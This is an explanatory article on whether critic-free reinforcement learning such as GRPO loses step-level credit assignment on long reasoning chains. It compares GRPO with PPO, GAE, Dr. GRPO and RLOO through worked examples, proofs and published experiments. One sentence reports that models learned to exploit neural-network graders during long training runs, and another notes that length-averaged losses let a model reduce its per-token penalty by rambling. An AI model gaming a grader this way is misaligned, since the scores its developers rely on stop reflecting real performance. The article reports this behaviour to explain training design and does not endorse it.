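# Does critic-free reinforcement learning lose credit assignment on long chains of reasoning?

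## How reasoning models are trained on final answers, and what a critic adds

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, at length before it gives an answer. Developers start with a model already trained to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm updates the model's parameters to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the score usually depends only on whether the final result is right, not on the working. A response can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments), and they all receive the same score.

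Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response made its final answer right or wrong. The traditional tool is a critic, a second network that reads a half-finished response and predicts how it will turn out. The most common open training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has no critic and gives every token in a response the same credit. Researchers disagree about how much this hurts training as chains of reasoning get longer.

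### Tokens, rewards and the policy gradient

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and samples one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this as a decision process. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written before step $t$, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is $s_t$ with that token appended. The only randomness comes from the model's sampling. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that assigns the probabilities, where $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. A response is one complete attempt, from prompt to final answer.

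*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, puts the length of a response at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a deliberately sparse reward. The model was asked to give its final answer in a fixed format, which was compared with a reference answer by rule. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Programs had to pass test cases, and a separate reward covered layout. The team chose not to use a neural network to grade the reasoning or the answers because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

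To turn rewards into learning, nearly every method in this field uses a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter, reduces it to one line:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes token $a_t$ more likely at that point in the text. It is multiplied by the advantage $A_t$, whose sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely and whose size determines how large the update is. Training sums these updates over all the tokens in a batch of responses. The methods below differ mainly in how they compute $A_t$.

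### One step that decides the answer

Suppose a model tries four times to answer the question "How many real numbers x satisfy x² = 5x?" The correct answer is two, since x can be 0 or 5.

- Response 1 moves everything to one side, factors it as x(x − 5) = 0, and answers two.
- Response 2 divides both sides by x, gets x = 5, checks that 25 = 25, and answers one.
- Response 3 makes the same mistake at greater length.
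- Response 4 also divides by x and gets x = 5, but then tries x = 0, sees that it works as well, and answers two.

The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. A reader who knows school algebra can see that responses 2 and 3 failed because they divided by x, and that response 4 succeeded despite doing the same, but that information is not in the four rewards alone.

A value function would give each token its own credit. The value $V(s)$ of a partial response $s$ is the expected final reward if the policy continues from there. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is the probability of success. The true advantage of a token is the expected reward after writing it minus the expected reward before. Since the reward arrives only at the end and each token only extends the text, the advantage is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in the probability of success.

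Suppose the model has a 0.5 chance of success when it reads the question. If it divides by x, the chance drops to 0.2 rather than 0, because it occasionally catches the error. If it then notices that it lost the solution x = 0, the chance rises to 0.95. Dividing by x therefore has an advantage of −0.3 and noticing the lost solution has one of +0.75, which roughly matches how a good teacher would judge the two steps.

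The true $V$ is unknown, so a critic has to learn it. The standard method trains a network to predict, at every token, the final reward for the response, and penalises the squared error. These predictions can serve as a baseline, an estimate of expected reward that training subtracts from the actual reward. If the model always answers a question correctly, the baseline and the reward are both 1, so another correct answer adds nothing to the update. As long as the baseline does not depend on the token being judged, it changes the noise in the update but not the average. The predictions can also be used for bootstrapping, which relies more heavily on the critic because it replaces the final reward with the critic's prediction at a slightly later token.

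### GAE and PPO

Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, is a dial between the two uses. It starts from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ (zero until the end) and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which language-model training normally sets to 1. The advantage is then a weighted sum of this surprise and all the later ones:

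$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At λ = 0 only the next prediction counts, and the advantage is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus a baseline. For response 4, with a perfect critic and each step treated as a single action, the two settings give:

| Step in response 4 | Chance of success before and after | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
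|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by x | 0.50, then 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| Notices x = 0 | 0.20, then 0.95 | +0.75 | +0.80 |
| Answers "two" | 0.95, then 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The top row shows that at λ = 1, the mistake in this response gets a positive advantage estimate even with a perfect critic, because the response still reached the correct answer. The estimate becomes negative only with bootstrapping, which depends on the critic's accuracy. The 2015 paper shows that estimates at λ = 1 are noisy but correct on average, however bad the critic is. Setting λ to 0 greatly reduces the noise but introduces a systematic error whenever the critic is wrong.

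The choice of λ matters more for longer responses. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, points out that at the common setting of λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. In a response of 20,000 tokens, the training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates and hardly at all from whether the answer was right.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes these advantages and limits how much the policy can change in response. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from one batch of samples without wrecking the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

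$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, if a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 does not improve the objective any further. Changes that make the objective worse still count in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, clipping at 0.2 gave an average normalised score of 0.82, compared with −0.39 with no limit.

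Clipping and advantage estimation are separable parts, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. GRPO keeps PPO's clip and replaces the source of the advantage.

### GRPO, and two cousins

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and the group's average reward stands in for the critic:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

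The subscript is $i$, for the response. There is no $t$. Every token in response $i$ gets the same number.

In the group of four, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by $G-1$, gets ±0.87.) In response 4, the tokens that divide by x and the tokens that catch the error all get +1. In response 2, the harmless check that 25 = 25 gets −1, the same as the division that led to the wrong answer.

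If all four responses had been right, or all four wrong, each reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The model learns nothing from the rewards in such a group, even though generating it takes as much compute as any other. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these groups silent, and DAPO, a later GRPO variant, filters them out.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies two quirks in GRPO's formula that have nothing to do with critics. One is that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. By the formula for binary rewards in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a group of eight answers with one correct has a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the division triples its advantages, while it only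 doubles those of an evenly split group. The evenly split group still has more total weight, because its absolute advantages sum to 8, against about 5.3 for the lopsided group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, therefore overstates the effect when it says the formula almost ignores contested questions.

The other quirk is that GRPO averages the loss over each response's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so a model can reduce the penalty per token by rambling.

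Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") is that paper's repair. It drops both divisions and leaves

$$A_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

which gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 here. In a test on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO kept lengthening responses after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO did not, and its wrong answers came out much shorter. The same authors found the length division in five open-source implementations of PPO, so having a critic was no protection. Credit within a response stays uniform under Dr. GRPO.

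REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others only. For response 1, the other rewards are 0, 0 and 1, whose mean is ⅓, so its advantage is +⅔; responses 2 and 3 get −⅔. Leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate strictly unbiased, but this makes little difference in practice. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), a paper from the French company Mistral AI, shows that the Dr. GRPO advantage is the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$. For response 1, that is ¾ × ⅔ = ½.

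### How the critic fell out of use

PPO was first used to train language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the chat assistants of 2022 and 2023. People compared pairs of responses, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and PPO trained the policy against the reward model. Responses were around 500 tokens long, by Zhang's account, and using a critic was standard.

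The critic takes up a lot of memory. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, counted up to four large models in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic. They argued that if only a complete response receives a reward, it makes more sense to treat the whole response as one action than to treat each token as a separate decision. Their experiments supported this. As they lowered λ from 1, which gave the critic's predictions more weight, the reward fell steadily. Plain REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with a simple baseline, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO also did well. Their explanation was that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so there is little of the noise that critics are meant to reduce. The tasks were summaries and chat replies, though, so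 this explanation may not hold for responses forty times as long.

*DeepSeekMath* appeared the same month and brought the critic-free approach to mathematics. Its policy had 7 billion parameters and generated 64 responses per question, each limited to 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek used GRPO again for its general models V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and then for DeepSeek-R1 and its predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero was eventually trained with responses of up to 65,536 tokens. The limit had grown 64-fold in a year, and GRPO still gave every token in a response the same credit.

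DeepSeek dropped the critic partly to save memory, since a critic is typically about as large as the policy and has to be trained as well as stored. *DeepSeekMath* also observes that rewarding only the last token makes it hard to train a critic whose value estimates are accurate at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a reason specific to long reasoning: the model often revises what it wrote earlier, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final result, as Response 4 shows on a small scale.

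People who want critics back largely concede that accurate critics are hard to train. *VAPO* explains that the usual practice of starting the critic from a reward model introduces an error, because a reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to score unfinished ones too low. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that PPO's critic makes biased value predictions on competition-style mathematics. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the training signal, in which every partial text in a response gets nearly the same target, however much progress it represents.

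Critic-free training also caught on because it is simpler. It has no second training loop to maintain and no λ to tune, and DeepSeek had found PPO highly sensitive to λ. But using a group means generating many responses to every prompt, and as Venkatraman and colleagues point out, training has to wait for the slowest of them.

### What the dispute is about

*VAPO* acknowledges that critic-free methods work remarkably well, but argues that critics have a "higher performance ceiling" if they can be trained properly. In long reasoning, a subtle error at one step can ruin everything after it, and a critic could in principle find that error. A critic could also give less noisy estimates and apply what it learned from one response to another.

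Manvi and colleagues make the complaint more sharply, blaming outcome rewards for unstable and inefficient learning on long tasks. Their opening example is a response like number 4, in which the model errs and then recovers. Their critic penalises only the error and rewards the correction, whereas GRPO credits the entire response, "preventing fine-grained adjustments". Even *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), which uses a relative of GRPO to train reasoning over long documents, describes its own fixes as stabilising training without solving the credit assignment problem.

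Ahmadian and colleagues, by contrast, hold that modelling partial responses is unnecessary, at least for training on preferences. DeepSeek says a well-tuned PPO can come close to GRPO but needs more resources. Zhang takes an intermediate view, calling uniform credit a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories.

Advocates of critics also disagree about how to use them. Venkatraman and colleagues keep λ at 1 and use the critic only as a better baseline, because they want to avoid the bias from lower settings. Manvi and colleagues want to rely much less on the final reward and use the critic to score tokens directly. Based on the table for response 4, only the second approach would penalise the division by x.

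Much of the argument runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One is that a single sampled response, under GRPO, carries no step-level credit. This is true by construction when the only reward is for the outcome, and nobody disputes it. (*DeepSeekMath* also tried a version in which a separate model scored each step, so uniform credit belongs to the outcome reward as much as to the group.)

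Giving every step in a response the same credit does not make GRPO's average update point the wrong way, so with enough responses GRPO would not keep teaching the model to divide by x. In the invented example, two in ten of the responses that divide by x recover and eight fail. Against a baseline of 0.5, the division gets +0.5 twice and −0.5 eight times. The average is −0.3, which is the step's true advantage, even though no single response gives it that credit. An update that was wrong on average would be a serious problem. The 2015 GAE paper calls bias "more pernicious" than noise because bias remains even with unlimited samples. GRPO does have biases of this kind, which come from the two divisions in its formula, but Dr. GRPO removes them without adding a critic.

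The remaining claim is that the update is noisier and so needs more samples. With one response that divides by x, there is a one-in-five chance that the update rewards the mistake. Every harmless token in that response also gets a push of the same size, and those pushes cancel only over many responses. The GAE paper gives a general reason to expect this to worsen with length, because the effect of any one action is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. How much noisier the update is depends on how long the responses are, how many of them go into each update, and how accurate a critic would have been in place of the group average.

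## What the mathematics says about a gradient without a critic

In the algebra example, averaging two lucky recoveries and eight failures gave the division by x its true credit of −0.3. A short proof shows that averaging gives any step in any response its true credit, so uniform credit does not turn the average update in the wrong direction. The proof leaves out several things that real training runs do, and it does not cover noise.

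### Why uniform credit averages out

Take one position in a response, where the text so far is $s$ and the policy is about to pick a token $a$. Let $b$ be any number that the choice of $a$ cannot affect. Its average contribution to the update at this position is

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

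The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so when the parameters change, the changes in these probabilities cancel. Subtracting $b$ from the reward therefore does not change the expected update.

Now give the token the final reward $R$ minus a baseline, as critic-free methods do. Once the policy has written $a$, the text is $s'$ and the average final reward is $V(s')$. Averaged over everything the policy might write afterwards, the token's credit is $V(s') - b$. Since $V(s)$ is also a number that the choice of $a$ cannot affect, it can take the place of $b$:

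$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(V(s')-V(s))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The left side uses uniform credit, and the right side uses the true advantage, which a perfect critic would supply. The argument does not depend on the length of the response.

Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the baseline $b$ may use any information that is independent of the current token, given the text before it. This includes the rewards of the other responses in the group, but not the response's own reward. Including that reward in the group average only rescales the update, however, as the comparison of Dr. GRPO with RLOO showed.

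How good a baseline is the group average? Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrote the update, without the division by the standard deviation, as an average over all pairs of responses to a prompt. Each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(\psi_i-\psi_j)(R_i-R_j)$$

where $\psi_i$ is the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the tokens of response $i$. Two right answers contribute nothing, and neither do two wrong ones. A right answer paired with a wrong one moves the policy towards the first and away from the second.

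They use this form to derive the error of the update, which equals the error of an "oracle" whose baseline is the exact success rate for the prompt, plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of the group size. They consider the remainder negligible at the 64 responses per question used in *DeepSeekMath*.

Their abstract describes this as GRPO matching an algorithm with access to the true value function, which is easy to misread because that algorithm has access only to the value of the prompt. The theorem shows that GRPO comes close to the best baseline that stays constant throughout the response. It does not compare GRPO with a critic whose estimate changes from token to token, which is the kind people want back.

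The analysis explains why larger groups are not always better. When the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so the error is lowest at some intermediate group size. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines the same trade-off and links large gradient errors to unstable updates and, in severe cases, policy collapse.

### Where the proof stops holding

Four common features of training break the proof's conditions, and they do different kinds of damage.

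Of these, dividing by the standard deviation harms credit assignment least. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that with large groups the expected update for a prompt is the true gradient divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate on that prompt, so the direction is unchanged. With rewards of 0 and 1, the direction is also unchanged for small groups, because the expected advantage has only two values, one for right answers and a lower one for wrong answers, which is equivalent to a rescaled reward minus a baseline.

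GRPO changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others, but not how credit is divided among the steps of a single answer. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO maximises an arcsine transformation of the success rate $p$, because the weight it gives each prompt, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. On that scale, raising the success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

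Dividing by the length of the response is worse, because the length depends on the tokens the policy chooses. With a fixed baseline $b$, the expected update increases the average of $(R-b)/L$, where $R$ is the reward and $L$ is the length, instead of the average of $R$. Using more samples makes the estimate of this wrong objective more precise but does not correct it.

Clipping drops some tokens from the update and leaves a biased sample. If a training run makes only one update from each batch of fresh responses, clipping has no effect because the token probabilities have not changed yet.

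Stale data is the exception that matters most for long reasoning. Large training runs often update the policy with responses that a slightly older version wrote. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO corrects for this using only the current token's probability ratio and omits the ratios of all earlier tokens. This reduces noise but introduces a systematic bias.

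If an update has made each of 10,000 earlier tokens 0.1% more likely, the omitted factor is the product of their ratios, about 22,000. PPO uses the same per-token ratio, so having a critic does not remove this problem.

### Two choices, one of which matters

An average can be right even when nearly every sample is wrong. A small example shows how this happens and what a critic could do about it.

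Suppose a policy makes two choices in each response, independently and with equal probability for each option. One is a step in the argument, which alone determines the reward. The right step earns 1 and the wrong step earns 0. The other is whether to write "So" or "Thus", which has no effect on the answer. The right step then has a true advantage of +0.5, the wrong step has −0.5, and both wordings have zero.

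Here is a balanced group of four, with the group mean of 0.5 as the baseline and no division by the standard deviation:

| Response | Turn | Wording | Reward | Credit for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | So | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | right | Thus | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | wrong | So | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | wrong | Thus | 0 | −0.5 |

The right turn receives +1 in total and the wrong turn receives −1. "So" and "Thus" each receive +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. Uniform credit therefore leaves net credit only on the step that matters.

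If response 2 also uses "So", the rewards stay the same, but "So" now has a net +0.5 and "Thus" has −0.5. The policy learns to prefer "So", even though the word has no effect on the reward.

In groups with two right and two wrong answers, the wording usually gets false credit. Of the 16 cases, this false credit is half as large as the turn's credit in 8 and as large as the turn's in 2. In the other 6, the wording gets no net credit. The false credit favours "So" as often as "Thus", so it cancels over many groups. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the general problem reward aliasing and notes that it can increase the variance of the gradient.

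An exact value function helps, but how much depends on the order of the two choices. If the wording comes after the turn, the value is already 1 or 0 when the wording is chosen. Using the critic as a baseline (λ = 1) then gives the wording a credit of $R - V(s) = 0$ in every response, which removes the false credit.

If the wording comes before the turn, the value is still 0.5 when the policy picks the word. At λ = 1, the credit is $R - 0.5$, the same as with the group mean, so "So" again gets a false +0.5 even with a perfect critic. Full bootstrapping (λ = 0) reduces the credit to zero because the value is 0.5 both before and after the word.

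| Net credit to "So" in the unbalanced group | Group mean | Exact critic, λ = 1 | Exact critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording after the turn | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording before the turn | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

A critic that serves only as a baseline therefore reduces noise in the credit given to tokens after the decisive step. Reducing it for earlier tokens requires bootstrapping. The baseline alone could remove a lot of noise when a long response goes wrong early and carries the error through thousands of tokens, but very little when the decisive insight comes near the end.

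Bootstrapping can bias the gradient when the critic is inexact. Suppose the wording comes first, and the critic predicts 0.6 after "So" but the correct 0.5 everywhere else before the turn. At λ = 0, "So" gets +0.1 every time and "Thus" gets 0, so the policy drifts towards "So" however many responses it samples. At λ = 1, the same error only shifts the baseline for the turn, which changes the gradient's noise but not its average.

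### How fast the noise can grow with length

The example also shows the effect of length if each response has one decisive turn and $n$ choices of wording. The turn and the wordings are all coin tosses, each controlled by its own parameter, and the baseline stays at 0.5.

Every response pushes the turn's parameter in the correct direction, since rewarding a right turn and penalising a wrong one have the same effect on it. Each response also pushes every wording parameter by the same amount in a random direction. With $n$ wordings, the squared noise in one response is $n$ times the squared signal, and averaging over $B$ responses reduces this ratio to $n/B$. With 1,000 wordings, the noise therefore falls to the size of the signal after 1,000 responses.

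If the turn comes halfway through, an exact critic at λ = 1 removes the noise from the second half, so half as many responses are enough. At λ = 0, an exact critic removes the noise from both halves.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, prove a general version of this as an upper bound. They take the plain estimator, which multiplies the reward of a response by the sum of its token gradients. Write $X_t$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, $H$ for the number of tokens and $\hat g$ for the estimate from one response. Then

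$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R^2\,\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H}X_t\Big\|^2\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{H}X_t\Big\|^2\;=\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2\;\le\;CH$$

The steps are short:

- A variance is never larger than the corresponding mean square.
- The reward lies between 0 and 1, so dropping $R^2$ can only make the expression larger.
- Multiplying out the squared sum gives products of different tokens' gradients. These average to zero, because the expected value of $X_t$ is zero whatever came before it. This is the proof about baselines again, with $b = 1$.
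- $C$ is a cap on the mean squared size of a single token's gradient.

Averaging over $B$ independent responses divides the bound by $B$. A task twice as long therefore needs a batch at most twice as large to keep the same bound.

This bound grows much more slowly than the classical one for tasks with a reward at every step, which grows as $H^3$. In those tasks, the total reward can itself grow with $H$, and the bound depends on its square. A single final score between 0 and 1 does not grow with $H$, so the sparse reward that makes credit assignment hard also limits the variance.

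The bound assumes fresh responses from a fixed policy and a cap $C$ that does not rise with length. To bound noise relative to signal, Wei and colleagues also assume that the true gradient does not shrink as tasks get longer. This last assumption is the most worrying, because a model that almost never solves the longer problems has little signal, so the relative noise could grow faster than $H$.

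The bound covers a fixed baseline for each prompt, but it does not cover GRPO's group mean, bootstrapped advantages or averaging over responses of different lengths, all of which are used in practice.

It is also only an upper bound. A two-way choice that the policy makes with 99% confidence contributes about a twenty-fifth as much to the sum as an evenly split one. A 20,000-token response in which nearly every token is almost certain may therefore have only as much noise as a few hundred uncertain choices. This partly supports Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation of why simple methods succeed on chat, though long reasoning also has more uncertain choices. In the harder of the two simulated control tasks that Wei and colleagues measured, GRPO's relative noise rose 28-fold as the horizon rose 40-fold.

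### Does GRPO learn which step matters?

Two analyses from 2026 appear to give opposite answers to this question.

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) describe a "fundamental credit assignment failure". Their main theorem is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. From this and a measurement of the gradient, they conclude that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step in a chain of reasoning matters.

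Pang and Wang, at the University of Illinois, prove that GRPO recovers the same token-level credit as an actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with a critic. They argue, as above, that the advantage of a response is the sum of the changes in success probability along it, divided by the standard deviation, and that averaging leaves each token with only its own change.

The two papers make nearly the same assumptions. Both assume that the only reward comes at the end, and both leave out clipping and the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Only Pang and Wang divide by the standard deviation, but this makes no difference to credit within a response. The main difference is that Mishra and colleagues describe the credit in one sampled group, while Pang and Wang average over the policy's possible responses and let the group grow large.

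The theorems do not contradict each other, but the conclusion about which step matters does not follow from the theorem about uniform credit. Mishra and colleagues themselves prove that a baseline that depends only on the text so far introduces no bias, and they call GRPO exact when the model writes a single uninterrupted response. If GRPO is exact on average, it can learn which step matters. The open question is how many samples that takes, and neither paper answers it.

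Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses. For each group, they stacked the responses' gradient contributions as the rows of a matrix and computed its effective rank, which is roughly the number of distinct directions in which the rows point. The effective rank stayed near 2 for every group size, although groups of 8 could have reached 7.

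An effective rank of 2 is the maximum for groups of 2, so that result shows no collapse. The low rank for groups of 8 is more interesting, but the experiment cannot show that uniform credit caused it, because no run used a critic or step-level credit. Responses to the same simple question may just resemble one another, which is also the paper's own hypothesis. Each update also averages the rows, so it is a single direction in parameter space with or without a critic. Larger groups learned faster despite the constant rank.

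Mishra and colleagues also argue that on long multi-turn tasks, GRPO's bias grows with every turn. The term they call bias is the sum of the rewards already received and the difference between the value now and the value at the start. Both are fixed before the model takes its next action, so by their own proof about baselines, the term does not affect the expected gradient. It can add a lot of noise, which is a good reason to want a critic on these tasks, but a large enough batch would average the noise out.

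In Pang and Wang's proof, step-level credit comes from averaging over many responses in which the steps vary. The group supplies only the baseline, although they write that the credit emerges "from group statistics alone". The proof does not guarantee that a training run of realistic length will average over enough responses.

### An experiment on which strategies GRPO rewards

Pang and Wang also ran an experiment in which the reasoning is easy to classify. The model sees an output and the source code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find inputs that produce that output. It can work backwards through the function, which they call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration.

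Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained with GRPO for 200 updates, each using 16 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The training set used 18 functions for which several inputs give the same output, and the model had to find two such inputs. The reward was mostly the share of correct solutions, with a tenth for format, and did not depend on how the model reasoned. Another model labelled the strategies, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 responses.

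On unseen functions of the same kind, the trained model reached about 91% accuracy and used derivation 85% of the time. Outcome rewards were enough to produce careful reasoning on these functions. On functions that change the length of the string, accuracy was 6.0% and the model used derivation only 48.0% of the time. Much of the failure came from endless guessing.

A second model was then trained on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with exactly one solution, where blind guessing rarely works. Accuracy on the original type of problem hardly changed. On the length-changing functions, accuracy rose to 25.2% and derivation rose to 91.6%. Over three runs each, the first model averaged 5.3% accuracy and the second 21.7%. Cutting the response limit from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens, or banning certain digits from the solutions, also raised the share of derivation.

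This is good evidence that GRPO can favour one way of reasoning over another without step-level rewards. It is weaker evidence for the proposition about individual tokens, because a strategy runs through the whole response and credit for the whole response is enough to select it. In the first model, a simple classifier could predict the strategy from the network's activations before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment also had no actor-critic run for comparison.

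The clearest sign of a step-level problem comes from an extra test in which a model was trained on three single-solution problems for every original one. This model used derivation most often but was less accurate than the model trained on the equal mix. In an audit of 128 prompts on which the variants disagreed, 32.8% of its responses contained execution errors such as faulty modular arithmetic, compared with 24.2% for the equal mix. Pang and Wang attribute this to less practice at finding several solutions. Whatever the cause, choosing a good strategy did not ensure that the model carried out each step correctly.

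### Credit from shared openings

Another defence of GRPO is that it already assigns credit to individual steps. Responses to the same prompt often begin with the same tokens. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove that wherever responses in a group share an opening, GRPO behaves as if it had a process reward model, which is a model that scores the intermediate steps of a response.

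Suppose three of the six responses in a group start with the same tokens and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The group mean is 0.42. The update adds up the advantages of the three responses that share the opening, and the total is the same as if each copy of the opening had been scored by the average reward of those three responses, 0.33. Because 0.33 is below the group mean, each copy in effect gets a normalised advantage of −0.22, even in the response that earned a reward of 1. The average of 0.33 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the opening's value, based on three continuations.

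The proof is correct if each batch is used for one update and the loss weights every token in the group equally. It is also consistent with the pairwise formula of Zhou and colleagues. When two responses share an opening, their gradients for those tokens are identical and cancel in $\psi_i-\psi_j$, so only tokens from the first difference onward receive credit from that pair.

This refines the claim that GRPO has no step-level credit, which is true of a single response but not of a group whose responses share openings. The theorem adds no information to the update. It shows that two ways of writing the same sum are equal, so any noise in one is also in the other.

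Sullivan and Koller looked for this kind of credit in a real run, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no shared opening, and every group of 36 had one. But a group passes this test if just two of its responses start with the same word. The share of tokens inside shared openings is more informative, and it rose sharply as the validation reward levelled off, when the policy had less variety left to learn from.

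Long responses probably benefit little from sharing their opening tokens. If two responses have a 99% chance of agreeing on each next token, they share about 100 tokens on average before they diverge, and the chance that they still agree after 1,000 tokens is about 1 in 23,000. A larger group has more pairs and so somewhat longer overlaps, but a decisive step at token 8,000 will almost always belong to a single response, so it receives only that response's outcome reward.

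Sullivan and Koller consider the negative credit for the opening in the example a defect because it makes the best response less likely. Their remedy, λ-GRPO (unrelated to the λ of GAE), divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share it. They tested it on a toy task with four left-or-right moves, where one path earned 1, the other paths that began the same way earned −1, and the rest earned 0.7. By the end of training, GRPO never took the best path, while λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time.

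GRPO assigned credit correctly on this task. If the policy chooses at random, the first move of the best path leads to an average reward of −0.75, so an exact critic would also penalise it. Sullivan and Koller report that the GRPO models generated the best path early in training but failed to exploit it. Penalising the first move makes the whole path rarer, however well it ends. Dividing by the number of copies biases the expected gradient, and here the bias happened to help.

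On real mathematics problems, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models. Part of that margin comes from a weak baseline. In one of the four settings, training with GRPO lowered the model's average score from 51.8% to 48.4%.

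## How much a final-answer reward can reveal about individual steps

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, however long the response. It carries less on hard problems. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the reward carries about 0.08 bits on average, because nearly every response earns the expected 0. A person who marks the first wrong step in a 20-step solution, or confirms that there is none, chooses among 21 possibilities and can supply up to 4.4 bits.

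Outcome supervision gives a response one score for its result, while process supervision scores or labels each step. The lack of step-level feedback limits every method that learns from final answers, with or without a critic.

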